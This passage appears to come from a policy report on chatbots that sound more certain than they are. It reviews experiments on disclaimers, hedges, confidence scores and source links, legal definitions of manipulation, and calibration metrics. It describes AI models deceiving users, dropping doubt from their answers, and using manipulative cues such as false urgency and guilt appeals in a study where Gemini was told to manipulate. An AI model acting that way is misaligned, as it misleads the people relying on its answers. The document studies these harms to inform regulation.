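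The artificial settings could bias the results in either direction. Steyvers and colleagues told participants not to look up the trivia answers, which removed the obvious protection against a confident mistake. Participants in these experiments also didn't risk a tax penalty or a sick child, and people with more to lose might check more carefully. On the other hand, asking people to rate an answer's accuracy prompts them to think about errors, while most users at home are thinking about their tax or their rash.

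Together, the experiments make it likely that stated certainty raises people's confidence in an answer, and Park and colleagues provide some evidence that it also makes them less likely to object. There is much less evidence that it changes consequential decisions. Long explanations and dense facts seem to matter at least as much, and rules that covered only words like "definitely" would not address them.

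### Whether better models mislead less

Many of these studies used models that are now obsolete. Current models make far fewer mistakes on such questions, so their unhedged answers give a more accurate impression of how reliable they are.

Greater accuracy also limits how many errors people can accept. Suppose a chatbot gets 200 of every 1,000 answers wrong and users accept 58% of the wrong ones, or 116 errors, as Palod and colleagues' participants did at that rate with one-sided explanations. If a better model got only 20 wrong, users would accept about 12 at the same rate, and at most 20 if they stopped checking altogether. The improvement outweighs any loss of vigilance as long as people ask the same number of questions.

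A user who encounters one of the remaining errors may be worse off. *Verification Without Distrust* points to evidence that how much people rely on AI depends on how vividly they remember its recent mistakes. A user who hasn't seen a mistake for months has little reason to suspect the next one. Zhang's warning that a more accurate model can be more dangerous rests on the same idea. The warning is plausible for each error, but the arithmetic shows that it need not hold for the total. The total would rise only if people also asked many more questions, though the harm could rise if they asked more serious ones.

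These experiments can't show how large the loss of vigilance would be, because their participants saw errors often. Half of the answers were wrong in Palod and colleagues' study, and 37% to 50% were wrong in Steyvers and colleagues'. Palod and colleagues chose the even split deliberately, because if the model were almost always right, even people who trusted every answer would look like good judges. To test rare errors, researchers would have to let people use a reliable chatbot for weeks before it made a mistake, then see whether a hedge on that answer made them check it.

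Average accuracy can also hide errors on the questions that matter most. A chatbot may answer almost everything about common medicines correctly and still guess about a rare interaction in the same assured prose. Its progress on other questions then makes that tone more misleading, because users learn to trust it even where it is unreliable.

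## Do warnings and expressed uncertainty help users?

Researchers have tested four main ways to stop people from accepting wrong AI answers: fixed disclaimers, hedged wording, visible confidence scores, and links to sources. Each can fail by having no effect or by making people reject right answers along with wrong ones. A warning that led people to reject every answer would prevent all accepted errors but make the chatbot useless. Judging a remedy therefore requires knowing how it affects acceptance of both right and wrong answers.

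### Fixed disclaimers

Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, asked 400 people to answer two hard logic questions from the American law school entrance test and to estimate the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in photographs of two jars. Participants answered alone, saw advice from GPT-4o that was randomly good or bad, and then answered again. One group's advice ended with a disclaimer that began "Remember to verify this information". A second group saw the words the model was least sure of highlighted in red. For a third, the model argued for an answer without stating it.

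The table shows how often people followed advice that differed from their own first answer. For the jars, people counted as following the advice if they moved their answer more than halfway towards the model's number.

| Form of advice | Logic: good advice followed | Logic: bad advice followed | Jars: good advice followed | Jars: bad advice followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 66% | 56% | 80% | 61% |
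| With a disclaimer | 71% | 44% | 74% | 53% |
| Uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 38% | 80% | 58% |
| Answer implied, not stated | 58% | 37% | 45% | 45% |

Of the three changes, only the disclaimer made people significantly better at choosing which advice to follow on the logic questions. With the jars, it seems to have made people slightly warier of all advice, though those differences could be due to chance. No group's final answers were significantly more accurate than those of people who saw plain advice.

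One likely reason for the contrast is that people can check a logical argument by rereading it, but can't count jellybeans hidden inside a jar. If so, reminders to verify answers help only people who can check them. A saver could look up the Isa limit in a minute, but a patient may have no easy way to check a diagnosis.

*PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026) cites this experiment as evidence that simple, persistent disclaimers can be effective. The results for two logic questions support that claim, but the results for the jars support it less. The disclaimer also appeared within the advice, like the extra line in DeepSeek's medical answers, so the experiment provides little evidence about the banners Italy obtained.

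### The decline of medical disclaimers

Chatbots used to add disclaimers to many of their health answers, though no law required it. Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, put 500 medical questions to models released between 2022 and 2025, three times each. They counted answers in which the model said it was not a medical professional or could not give medical advice. The share fell from 26.3% for models released in 2022 to 12.4% for 2023, 7.5% for 2024 and 0.97% for 2025. GPT-4.5 and Grok 3 gave no such disclaimers.

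The decline was more uneven than those averages suggest. The figure for 2022 comes from a single model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, and Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash still gave disclaimers in 57.2% of its answers in 2024. Sharma and colleagues used the developers' programming interfaces, so they didn't see any notices that consumer apps display around an answer. They also didn't count advice to consult a doctor, because it isn't about the model's own limits.

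The share of AI answers that carry a warning depends heavily on what counts as one. *Curbside Chatbots* (2026) covers 35,055 answers from 41 models to questions about mental health. Only 11% said that the model was not qualified to give medical advice, but 85% recommended seeing a professional. Twenty-one of the models included the disclaimer in fewer than 2% of their answers. Mental health answers already carried more disclaimers than most other kinds, so the 11% doesn't show that disclaimers are coming back. In 2022, GPT-3.5 Turbo included a disclaimer in 80.7% of its mental health answers and 0.3% of its answers about the safety of medicines.

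Chatbots therefore still express caution about health, but mostly by telling people where to go next. That advice is useful, but it isn't a warning that the chatbot's answer may be wrong.

Neither count measured whether disclaimers protect anyone. Sharma and colleagues consider the loss of disclaimers dangerous and want every medical answer to include one that fits the seriousness of the question. They also found that models that read medical images more accurately tended to give fewer disclaimers. They see this as a safety concern, but a more accurate model also needs fewer warnings. The low rate of disclaimers in answers about medicines is harder to defend, because a wrong dose can do serious harm.

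### Hedges in the wording

In *I'm Not Sure, But* (2024), Kim, Liao and colleagues asked 404 people eight yes-or-no medical questions. Everyone could search the web, and most also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine. Half of those answers were wrong. In one group, half of the AI answers opened with a first-person hedge such as "I'm not sure, but it seems like". In another, the hedge was impersonal, such as "It's not clear, but".

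People who saw first-person hedges agreed with the AI on 74.8% of questions, compared with 80.9% for people who saw no hedges. They also answered more questions correctly, 72.8% against 63.9%. Agreement was also lower and accuracy higher among people who saw impersonal hedges, but neither difference was statistically significant.

The researchers then separated right and wrong AI answers in an exploratory analysis. Participants in the first-person group accepted 56.4% of wrong answers without a hedge and 48.0% of those with one. For right answers, the figures were 92.2% and 89.2%. Hedges therefore reduced acceptance more when the AI was wrong, even though the researchers had placed them at random across right and wrong answers. The hedges seem to have worked by prompting people to check. Participants in this group said they had used their own web search for 34.1% of hedged answers and 23.0%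 of unhedged ones.

Even with hedges, people using the AI did no better than a group without it, who got 74.2% right. This AI was right only half the time, so the comparison is unfair to real products. A more lasting problem is that people who saw first-person hedges were less willing to use the system, rating their willingness 2.91 out of 5, against 3.25 for people who saw no hedges. This gives companies a commercial reason to avoid hedging, which is a reason for a rule that binds all of them.

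Such a rule would need to be specific about wording. Zhou and colleagues measured how often people relied on an answer, depending on the phrase that introduced it. The rate was 4% for "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% for "I'm pretty sure it's", 68% for "I'm fairly sure it's" and 96% for "I am certain it's". A company could satisfy a vague duty to express uncertainty with "I'm fairly sure", and most people would still rely on the answer. Kim and colleagues, several of whom worked at Microsoft, advise regulators to avoid blanket requirements to express uncertainty until there is more research.

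### Confidence scores and colours

In experiments, numbers have done less to improve decisions than hedges have, although they look more exact. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 people AI answers to eight difficult medical questions. Half the answers were wrong. Some participants saw one uncertainty score for the whole answer, and some saw a diagram with a score for each step of the reasoning. Others saw the answer with its words shaded a darker red where the model's uncertainty was higher.

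| What participants saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Participants' own accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No uncertainty display | 82.7% | 51.7% | 65.7% |
| One score | 76.6% | 55.1% | 61.7% |
| A score for each step | 82.0% | 51.9% | 64.6% |
| Shaded words | 88.6% | 57.3% | 64.8% |

None of the displays made people more accurate. Shading, which is meant to draw attention to doubtful words, significantly increased agreement with the AI overall. Perhaps readers assumed the unshaded words were reliable. In Bo and colleagues' experiment, highlighting made people follow less of the AI's advice on the logic questions, so colour does not consistently increase or reduce how much people follow the AI.

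The step-by-step diagram also led participants to check answers less. Those who saw it clicked on a link for 31.8% of questions, compared with 55.7% for those who saw no display, and they ran fewer web searches. They seem to have treated the diagram as a substitute for looking up the answer.

These scores came from a small model, GPT-4o-mini, and Villavicencio and colleagues chose not to select only the good ones, because real systems are often overconfident too. The experiment therefore tested the effect of showing people mediocre scores, and better scores might help more.

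Unreliable confidence scores cause trouble for experts as well. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) studied 23 experienced quiz players who competed in teams with AI partners. On some questions, the players agreed on an answer and then saw two AI suggestions with confidence scores. When asked for the element midway between boron and fluorine, one AI suggested carbon with 93% confidence and the other correctly suggested nitrogen with 87%. When the players and the AI disagreed, using the AI's stated confidence to choose between their answers would have worked about as well as choosing at random.

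The players mostly handled the AI's suggestions well. They missed 3.9% of their opportunities to benefit from a correct suggestion, and wrong suggestions misled them in 1.7% of cases. But they knew a great deal about the subjects and had committed to an answer before seeing the AI's, protections that someone asking a chatbot about an unfamiliar tax rule lacks.

The largest study of such displays measured people's opinions of answers, not their decisions. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) showed 5,151 American adults one screenshot each of a chatbot answering a question about a houseplant, a physics problem or the dose of a blood pressure drug. The answer was right or wrong, and came with a confidence label, a percentage, source icons or nothing. People rated the accuracy of answers marked high-confidence at 3.77 out of 5, and those marked low-confidence at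 3.62. The marking changed ratings of right and wrong answers by about the same amount.

People were also poor at telling right answers from wrong ones without the marking. Right answers received an average rating of 3.78 and wrong ones 3.63, although the wrong medical answer gave a starting dose five times too high. Both versions of that answer included advice to consult a healthcare professional.

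Once people learned whether the answer was right, the type of indicator no longer affected their trust. This is weak evidence against indicators, because someone who knows the truth doesn't need a confidence label. The small effect beforehand is a better reason to doubt that indicators help. A confident mark on a wrong answer made trust fall further once people learned of the error, which gives companies some reason to avoid false confidence.

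Warren and colleagues also interviewed eight chatbot users and found that they disagreed about what a confidence percentage means. Some took it as the chance that the answer was right, others as the share of the answer that was accurate or how closely the answer matched its source. One thought high confidence meant that the chatbot had already checked the answer, so she wouldn't need to. A law that required chatbots to show a confidence percentage would also have to make companies explain what it measures.

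### Links to sources

Links let people check an answer, which a confidence score doesn't. Kim led a second experiment, reported in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2025), to test links. The 308 participants saw right and wrong AI answers to difficult factual questions, with or without three links and with or without a paragraph of explanation.

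| What came with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Links | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| An explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Links alone led people to accept fewer wrong answers and more right ones, while an explanation led them to accept more of both. Chatbots nearly always explain their answers, so comparing the last two rows is more realistic. There, links lowered acceptance of wrong answers by about six points and raised acceptance of right ones by less than two.

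However, 189 of the 308 participants never clicked a link. When the AI was wrong, people who clicked still found the right answer only 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for people who had links and ignored them. The people who clicked may also have been more careful to begin with. Adding links to an otherwise bare wrong answer raised participants' average confidence in their own final answer from 4.92 to 5.43 out of 7.

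The links in this experiment were real and relevant, and the linked pages were mostly accurate. That isn't always true of commercial products, as the unsupported claims in Google's AI Overviews show. A rule that required links but didn't require them to support the claim could make wrong answers more convincing.

Kim and colleagues also noticed that some wrong answers contradicted themselves. One answer gave Brazil's share of South America's population as more than two thirds, but gave the populations as 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People accepted 69.7% of wrong answers with an inconsistent explanation and 83.3% of those with a consistent one. Developers who remove contradictions without correcting the underlying error therefore take away a clue that users rely on.

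More detailed sourcing doesn't necessarily change what people do. Martin-Boyle and colleagues built a tool that matches each claim in an AI answer to evidence in scientific papers and flags claims without support. They asked 26 researchers to edit AI-written text, once with this tool and once with ordinary citations. The researchers trusted the AI less when they used the tool, but they didn't edit its text more than they did with ordinary citations. They were short of time and found the display cluttered. The study was small, but its participants were experts who had the evidence on screen.

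### Where a warning appears

An invented example shows why it matters which answers carry a warning. Suppose a chatbot gives 100 answers, 85 right and 15 wrong, and users accept 90% of each kind. In one version, the company puts the same warning on every answer, and acceptance falls to 75%. In another, it hedges only 20 answers, including 10 of the 15 wrong ones, and acceptance of those 20 falls to 50%.

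| | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| No warning | 13.5 | 76.5 |
| Warning on all 100 answers | 11.25 | 63.75 |
| Hedge on 20 answers, 10 of them wrong | 9.5 | 72.5 |

In the last row, users accept 90% of the five unhedged errors (4.5) and half of the ten hedged ones (5). With the targeted hedge, users accept fewer errors than with the general warning and reject far fewer right answers.

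If a warning lowers acceptance equally for every answer that carries it, then

right answers lost ÷ errors prevented = right answers with the warning ÷ wrong answers with the warning.

With the general warning, users lose almost six right answers for each error they avoid (85 ÷ 15). With the targeted hedge, they lose one (10 ÷ 10). Hedging 20 answers at random would cover about 17 right and three wrong, the same ratio as the general warning. A stronger warning prevents more errors, but only better targeting improves the ratio.

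Real users can do better than this if a warning makes them check the answer. The first-person hedges in Kim and colleagues' experiment lowered acceptance by 8.4 percentage points for wrong answers and 3.0 for right ones. If these effects held in the 100-answer example, hedging every answer would lead users to reject about 1.3 more wrong answers and 2.6 more right ones, or two right answers for each wrong one. A user who rejects a right answer may also look it up and reach the same conclusion, losing only time.

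A general warning can still be worthwhile where mistakes are dangerous. It is reasonable for six parents to call a pharmacist unnecessarily if that prevents one overdose, but few people would make six extra checks to avoid one wrong bus time. This supports targeting warnings by subject, as DeepSeek's extra line does, as well as by how likely an answer is to be wrong.

Both versions of the chatbot would comply with a law that only requires a warning. Lawmakers who want to prevent errors should ask what share of a system's wrong answers and what share of its right answers are hedged. In the example, those figures are 10 out of 15 and 10 out of 85. Whether current models can identify their doubtful answers that well is a separate technical question.

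### Warnings that people stop noticing

Most of these experiments lasted less than half an hour. Participants in Bo and colleagues' experiment typically finished in under ten minutes and saw the disclaimer at most four times. In Warren and colleagues' experiment, each person saw one screenshot. A regular chatbot user might see the same notice thousands of times a year.

Bo and colleagues raise the problem of alarm fatigue, in which people learn to ignore a warning that is usually unfounded. They suspect that fixed disclaimers work best for new or occasional users, and suggest displaying them only when error rates are particularly high. As models improve, a disclaimer on every answer will be unfounded more often, so fatigue should get worse. A hedge on a few doubtful answers should stay effective for longer, because it is rarer and more often justified. Both predictions are plausible, but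 none of these experiments followed users for long enough to test them.

The quiz tournament gives a little evidence about repeated use. Over successive rounds, the teams' error rate on the questions they discussed with AI partners fell from 28% to 18%. But the players could see from their score when they had trusted the wrong partner, and most chatbot users have no such score.

Other features of a product can work against its warnings. Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Is That Clear?*, asked 180 people to use an AI assistant for everyday decisions such as choosing a flat or planning a trip. For half of them, the assistant first asked two questions about their preferences. These people felt better understood, spent less time reviewing the recommendations and accepted more of them unchanged, including ones that broke a requirement in their instructions. They were especially likely to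 miss a mistake on a topic the assistant had asked about. Their general trust in the assistant was no higher.

A regulator would therefore learn little from testing a warning on its own in a short experiment. It would learn more by showing the warning to only some users of a finished product, then comparing how many wrong and right answers each group accepted after several months. Chatbot companies are best placed to run such a trial because they already have the users and can change what each group sees.

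## Can the law define manipulative presentation?

A legislature that wants to ban manipulative presentation has to say which kind of influence is wrong, because every useful answer influences people. A company's trial might show that confident wording leads users to accept more wrong answers, but that result alone would not show that the wording is manipulative. Cohen (2023), in *Are All Deceptions Manipulative or All Manipulations Deceptive?*, finds a "significant lack of agreement" about what either manipulation or deception means.

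An example helps to show what the disagreement is about. A woman who takes a blood pressure drug asks a chatbot whether she can safely add a common painkiller. It replies, "Yes, you can take them together." Four things could lie behind that sentence:

- Correct answer: the combination is safe, and the system had good grounds for saying so.
- Undetected error: the combination is unsafe, but nothing in the system signalled doubt.
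- Dropped doubt: the system's own estimate gave "yes" a 60% chance of being right, and the wording left this out.
- Sales wording: the company chose the flat style because tests showed that it kept subscribers.

She reads the same words each time, so she can't tell which of these has happened.

### Hidden influence

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Online Manipulation*, define manipulation as hidden influence on another person's decisions. Persuasion offers reasons and coercion removes acceptable options, but both work in the open. Manipulation works because people don't realise how someone is steering them, and it can use true information. Smokers who see frightening pictures on cigarette packets understand that health officials want to put them off smoking. The same pictures would be manipulative if the alcohol lobby had secretly paid for them to turn smokers into drinkers.

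Susser and colleagues also require that someone intends the influence to stay hidden, so the undetected error is not manipulation, however much harm it does. The sales wording fits their definition best, even if the answer is right, because the woman assumes that a flat "yes" reflects what is known about the drugs. The company could reply that everyone expects a business to adopt a manner its customers like. That argument is good for a friendly tone but weaker for certainty, because she takes certainty as information about her medicine.

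The omitted doubt is harder to classify. If training removed it without anyone at the company knowing, there is no manipulator. But Susser and colleagues accept that it can be difficult or impossible to establish how manipulation affected its targets, so they focus on "manipulative practices", strategies that a reasonable person should expect to result in manipulation. A regulator could apply that test to a company whose own records showed that its chatbot regularly left out serious doubts.

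### Influence that bypasses reflection

In *Fifty Shades of Manipulation*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2016) defines a statement as manipulative if it does not "sufficiently engage or appeal to" people's capacity for reflective choice. Susser and colleagues object that "sufficiently" is a value judgement. The definition could also make the correct answer manipulative, since it gives the woman nothing to reflect on, even though she asked a chatbot because she didn't want to study pharmacology.

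Baron (2016) suggests fixing this by separating good reflection from bad. Good reflection is open-minded and serves the person's own goals. Manipulation prevents such reflection or the choice it would have led to. The correct answer is not manipulative by this test because it leads the woman to the choice she would have made after thinking carefully.

In *Defining Manipulation*, Sunstein (2025) offers eight versions of the definition. The one he thinks may be best for law covers influence that is intended to affect thought or action, involves no lies or deception, and doesn't respect the victim's capacity for reflective choice. This definition requires less intent than Susser and colleagues' does. A company only has to intend to affect what people think or do, as any company that sells answers does. Dropping the doubt could qualify as manipulation, since the woman would have weighed a 60%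 chance differently from a plain "yes". The undetected error probably wouldn't. Sunstein distinguishes inadvertent falsehoods from lies, though he accepts that the speaker may have been negligent or reckless.

Anyone who copies this definition into a statute could inadvertently leave the worst version of the conduct out of the ban on manipulation, because the definition excludes deception. If the company with the sales wording knew that it would give users false beliefs about how reliable the answers were, Sunstein would call that deception. Existing consumer law would then have to deal with it.

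### What the user would endorse

In *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI*, published in a philosophy journal in 2025, Tarsney (2024) calls a statement deceptive about a question if it tends to move the listener's beliefs further from those she would endorse in "semi-ideal conditions". In these conditions, she has seen all the available relevant information and had enough time to think. A statement is manipulative if it tends to move her choices further from those she would endorse in the same conditions. Neither definition requires anyone to intend the effect or hide anything.

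Suppose the woman first thinks there is a 50% chance that the combination is safe. The chatbot's "yes" raises her estimate to 95%, but she would put it at 5% after reading everything available. The answer has moved her from 45 percentage points away from that informed estimate to 90, so the undetected error is deceptive. If her informed estimate would have been 99%, the same answer would have brought her closer to it, from 49 points away to four.

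On this test, whether omitting the doubt misled her about the drugs depends on whether the guess was right. But Tarsney's definition applies to one question at a time, and she also has a belief about how reliable the answer is. If she thinks it is 95% reliable but would say 60% after seeing the system's estimate, the wording deceived her about its reliability even if the drugs are safe together. Tarsney counts only information available to humanity as a whole, such as pages on the public internet. A company's unpublished estimates might not qualify, so a legislature that adopted the test would need to include them expressly.

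Tarsney ignores intention for two main reasons. Experts disagree about whether AI systems have intentions at all, and a system that talks people into harmful choices is dangerous whether or not it has them. He also wants stricter standards for AI than for people. Society tolerates a lawyer who claims to be confident in a doubtful case, partly because listeners know how to discount that confidence. They have less practice discounting it in a machine, which can also make such claims on a far larger scale.

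None of these scholars discusses the painkiller example, so the table applies their definitions to it.

| What lies behind the "yes" | Susser and colleagues: hidden influence | Sunstein: disrespect for reflection (2025 version) | Tarsney: distance from informed belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | Acceptable | Acceptable | Acceptable |
| Undetected error | Acceptable | Probably acceptable | Deceptive |
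| Dropped doubt | Manipulative if someone meant to hide it | Probably manipulative | Deceptive about reliability |
| Sales wording | Manipulative | Probably manipulative, unless it is deception | Depends on its effect |

The verdicts differ because the definitions protect different things. Susser and colleagues care about whether people control their own decisions, so a secret motive matters even when the advice is good. Sunstein cares about whether the speaker treats the listener as someone who can think. Tarsney cares about whether listeners end up with beliefs and choices they would endorse, and if they do, a company's greed is irrelevant.

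*Autonomy and online manipulation*, a reply to Susser and colleagues, argues that people can be manipulated and still be fully autonomous. On that view, only empirical testing can show that an online technology reduces autonomy. If so, evidence of a hidden motive wouldn't be enough to prove a breach of a law that forbids impairing users' autonomy.

### Intent, effect or knowledge

The best argument for requiring intent is fairness. A company can't prevent every mistake, but it can refrain from choosing words to exploit people. A rule based on intent makes clear what the company must avoid and reserves heavy penalties for conduct that deserves them.

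Berger (2026), in *Defining Strategic AI Deception Through Generalized Propositional Attitudes*, adds that definitions such as Tarsney's cover simple, less dangerous cases as well as serious ones. Berger would look for states inside the AI system that work like a belief that the statement is false and a desire that the listener accept it. Under this test, the dropped doubt would not count as deception, because a system that gives "yes" a 60% chance does not treat it as false. But Berger is concerned with large-scale risks from AI, and consumer law exists largely to deal with simple cases.

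However, the woman is equally misled whether or not anyone intended it. *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2025) warns that unintended manipulation by AI systems may be a much greater threat than people who deliberately use AI to manipulate. A rule based on intent also rewards companies for never testing how their wording affects users, because a regulator will then have no incriminating results to find.

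A rule based on what the company knew, or should have known, avoids the worst of both problems. Tarsney discusses a proposal by Evans and colleagues against "negligent falsehoods", which are statements that AI systems of the day should have been able to recognise as too likely to be false. He considers the proposal insufficient because an AI system can mislead people with true statements. But it comes close to what a rule on false certainty needs. It excuses errors that the technology offered no way to catch, and it could cover answers that leave out doubts.

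A legislature could adapt the proposal by asking whether the company knew or should have known that its wording overstated the system's grounds for an answer. The company could not then defend itself by showing that a guess happened to be right, or that it had avoided running tests. The sales wording would be lawful where the certainty was justified, since a company does nothing wrong by giving customers plain answers because they like them.

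### Which user, and compared with what

Suppose a million people ask the painkiller question, and 95% of them check with a pharmacist before taking anything. The average user comes to no harm, but the other 50,000 rely on the chatbot alone. The case for judging an answer by its effect on the average user is that most people benefit from plain language. A rule written for the most trusting reader would push companies to hedge everything.

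The case for protecting vulnerable users is stronger for chatbots than for posters or packaging, because a chatbot answers one person at a time and may already have information about her, such as that she is 80 and takes four medicines. Susser and colleagues worry that technology makes weaknesses easy to find and exploit. A company could use the same information to take more care with people who need it, but a duty to look for signs of age or illness would threaten their privacy. EU law already offers a compromise by considering the average member of a group whose vulnerability the trader could foresee. This suits medical questions, because a company can expect many people who ask about drug interactions to be ill or caring for someone who is.

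Any rule against distortion also needs a baseline for the wording. Jakubek (2026), in *The Legal Uncertainty of the Regulatory Regime Governing Online Choice Architecture*, a thesis on EU consumer law, points out that no online environment for making choices is truly neutral, so businesses need to know where the legal line is. Sentences aren't neutral either, since "Yes", "I think so" and "Ask a pharmacist" each push the woman in some direction. Opponents can fairly say that if no wording is neutral, a ban on distortion makes the regulator's preferred style the standard.

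Supporters can answer that the law could use a baseline other than neutral wording. Tarsney's method compares what people believe with what they would believe if they were well informed. But he concedes that testing this directly is not "remotely realistic to do at scale", since a single model would take thousands of hours of human work. He suggests building separate AI systems to check statements and add context, but those systems would first have to stop hallucinating. It would be more practical to compare the confidence of an answer with the system's accuracy on similar questions. If the system gets 60% of them right, an unqualified "yes" overstates its reliability, and an official can show this without favouring any particular style.

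### A broad standard or a list of banned cues

A list of banned practices is easier to obey and enforce, as with California's ban on implied health credentials. But a list can't cover an answer like "Yes, you can take them together", because the same words that mislead the woman when the system is guessing are appropriate when it has good grounds.

*Exploring the "Banality" of Deception in Generative AI* (Narwane, Gunawan and Kollnig, 2026) argues that chatbot deception tends to occur in default settings, automated suggestions and ordinary conversation, rather than in separate parts of an interface that an inspector could point to. That favours a broad standard, which can also cover tricks nobody has thought of yet. But a broad ban on "manipulation" would be hard to apply predictably. Sunstein says that manipulation comes in degrees and that no single account covers all of it, so a company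 facing a large fine could reasonably ask what degree is illegal.

Legislators can avoid much of this difficulty, including the philosophical dispute over what manipulation is, by leaving the word "manipulative" out of the law. They could instead forbid companies to present answers as more certain than the companies know, or should know, is justified, and limit the rule to subjects where mistakes do serious harm. This rule would cover the answer that left out its doubts but not the correct answer. Legislators could also ban a short list of practices that are never acceptable, such as claiming invented licences. Guilt trips and flattery would need separate rules.

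### Google DeepMind's test for manipulation

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, March 2026) is the most developed attempt to measure manipulation by a chatbot. The researchers, mostly at Google DeepMind, tested the company's own Gemini 3 Pro. They treat manipulation as a harmful kind of persuasion that deliberately bypasses or weakens people's ability to reason, for example by exploiting mental shortcuts or misrepresenting information. They distinguish it from rational persuasion, which gives people facts and reasons to weigh.

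Akbulut and colleagues separate harm in the process of manipulation from harm in its outcome. An attempt to manipulate people wrongs them even if it fails, because it doesn't respect their right to deliberate. The outcome is harmful only if the attempt succeeds and the change is against the person's interests. The researchers estimate process harm by counting manipulative cues in the model's replies, and use changes in people's beliefs and behaviour as a stand-in for outcome harm.

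*A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (2024) describes deception as successfully passing off false things as true, or the reverse. An undetected error in an AI answer would meet that description. Akbulut and colleagues build on that paper but define deception as deliberately causing false beliefs, which excludes such errors. The definition a drafter chose would therefore determine whether the law covered a large share of hallucinations.

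The nine studies involved 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Each person considered a public policy or a choice between two fictitious investment funds or two fictitious food supplements. One group read cards that favoured one side. The others chatted for at least five exchanges with a model that had a hidden goal of persuading them. In one version the researchers told the model to use manipulative cues, and in the other they told it not to deceive anyone or invent misinformation.

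The table covers people who initially opposed the position that the cards or the model promoted, and shows the percentage who changed sides. The percentages come from the paper's counts and odds ratios.

| Subject | Cards | Model with a hidden goal | Model told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Public policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Health supplements | 46% | 41% | 55% |

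Talking to the model also changed some behaviour. In the investment task, 62% of people who talked to the openly manipulative version and 60% of those who talked to the other version staked bonus money on their chosen strategy, compared with 52% of those who read cards. In the health task, neither version significantly affected whether people gave up part of their bonus for a trial of the supplement.

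An AI judge then searched the public policy conversations for eight cues:

- appeals to fear
- appeals to guilt
- maligning another group
- casting doubt on other sources of information
- casting doubt on the user's own perception
- false promises
- pressure to conform
- false urgency or scarcity

It found at least one cue in 30.3% of replies from the model told to manipulate and 8.8% of replies from the other version. Yet the two versions didn't differ significantly in how often they changed people's minds about policy. Appeals to fear and guilt were even correlated with less change, although the researchers did not correct for multiple comparisons.

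A regulator could not use this test as it stands to police false certainty, because false certainty is not among the eight cues. The judge would have flagged none of the four versions of the painkiller answer. The number of cues was also a poor predictor of whether people changed their minds, and the measure of changed minds includes people whom the model persuaded with good arguments.

The AI judge would also be difficult to defend in court. It was right 94.8% of the time on clear examples that experts had labelled, but it agreed with human reviewers only 57.3% of the time on a harder set that contained no obviously innocent replies. Disputed cases are likely to resemble the harder set.

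The choice of comparison also affects the results. The health cards, presented as reviews from a focus group, were more persuasive than the investment cards, which may be one reason the model looked weak on health. The cards were also slanted, so the experiment doesn't show how far the model moved people from a balanced view. Results also differed between countries, most often between India and the other two, so a company could not assume that a result from the UK would hold in India.

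The experimental design is more useful to a regulator than the scores. Random assignment and decisions involving real money are more relevant to consumer law than trust ratings are. In a trial like the one suggested for warnings, a company could restore expressions of doubt in the answers some users see, then count how many people in each group acted on a wrong answer. A trial involving medicines would have to end before anyone took a dose, as the supplement study did. It would also need a reliable measure of how much doubt to restore.

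## Can a regulator measure overconfidence?

To enforce a rule against unwarranted certainty, a regulator would have to compare how sure a chatbot's answers sound with how often they are right. Weather forecasters have long made this kind of comparison with percentages. The comparison is harder with chatbots because they mostly express certainty in words, or leave readers to infer it from an unqualified statement.

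### Scoring confidence in numbers

Suppose a chatbot attaches a percentage to every answer. An auditor can then calculate the expected calibration error (ECE), the same weighted average gap between confidence and accuracy that Steyvers and colleagues used:

ECE = Σ (nₘ ÷ N) × |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|

Group m contains nₘ answers with similar stated confidence, and N is the total number of answers. If a chatbot gives 60 answers at 90% confidence and gets 48 (80%) right, the gap is 10 percentage points. If it gives another 40 at 70% confidence and gets 28 (70%) right, the gap is zero. Its expected calibration error (ECE) across all 100 answers is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.06, or six percentage points.

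Expected calibration error (ECE) penalizes underconfidence and overconfidence equally, so a rule against overconfidence should count only the groups of answers in which confidence exceeds accuracy.

Confidence labels can also be useless when ECE is perfect. If a chatbot gets 800 of 1,000 answers right and labels every one "80% sure", its ECE is zero, but users can't tell from the labels which answers to check. Another chatbot also gets 800 right, but labels 800 answers "95% sure", of which 760 are right, and 200 answers "20% sure", of which 40 are right. Its ECE is also zero, but its users can see that the answers labeled "20% sure" are the ones that most need checking.

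The Brier score distinguishes the two chatbots:

Brier score = (1 ÷ N) × Σ (fᵢ − oᵢ)²

In this formula, fᵢ is the stated probability that answer i is right, and oᵢ is 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Lower scores are better. The chatbot with identical labels scores 0.8 × 0.2² + 0.2 × 0.8² = 0.16, and the discerning one scores 0.07.

However, the Brier score also rewards accuracy. A chatbot that claims to be 100% sure of everything and is right 88% of the time scores 0.12, which beats the calibrated chatbot's 0.16. A regulator that relied on the Brier score alone would therefore favour the overconfident chatbot over the calibrated but less accurate one.

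Researchers often add a measure called AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer was given higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. AUROC is 50% for the identical labels and 87.5% for the discerning ones. An auditor would need ECE to detect overclaiming and AUROC, or something like it, to check whether the expressed doubt helps distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

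### From words to numbers

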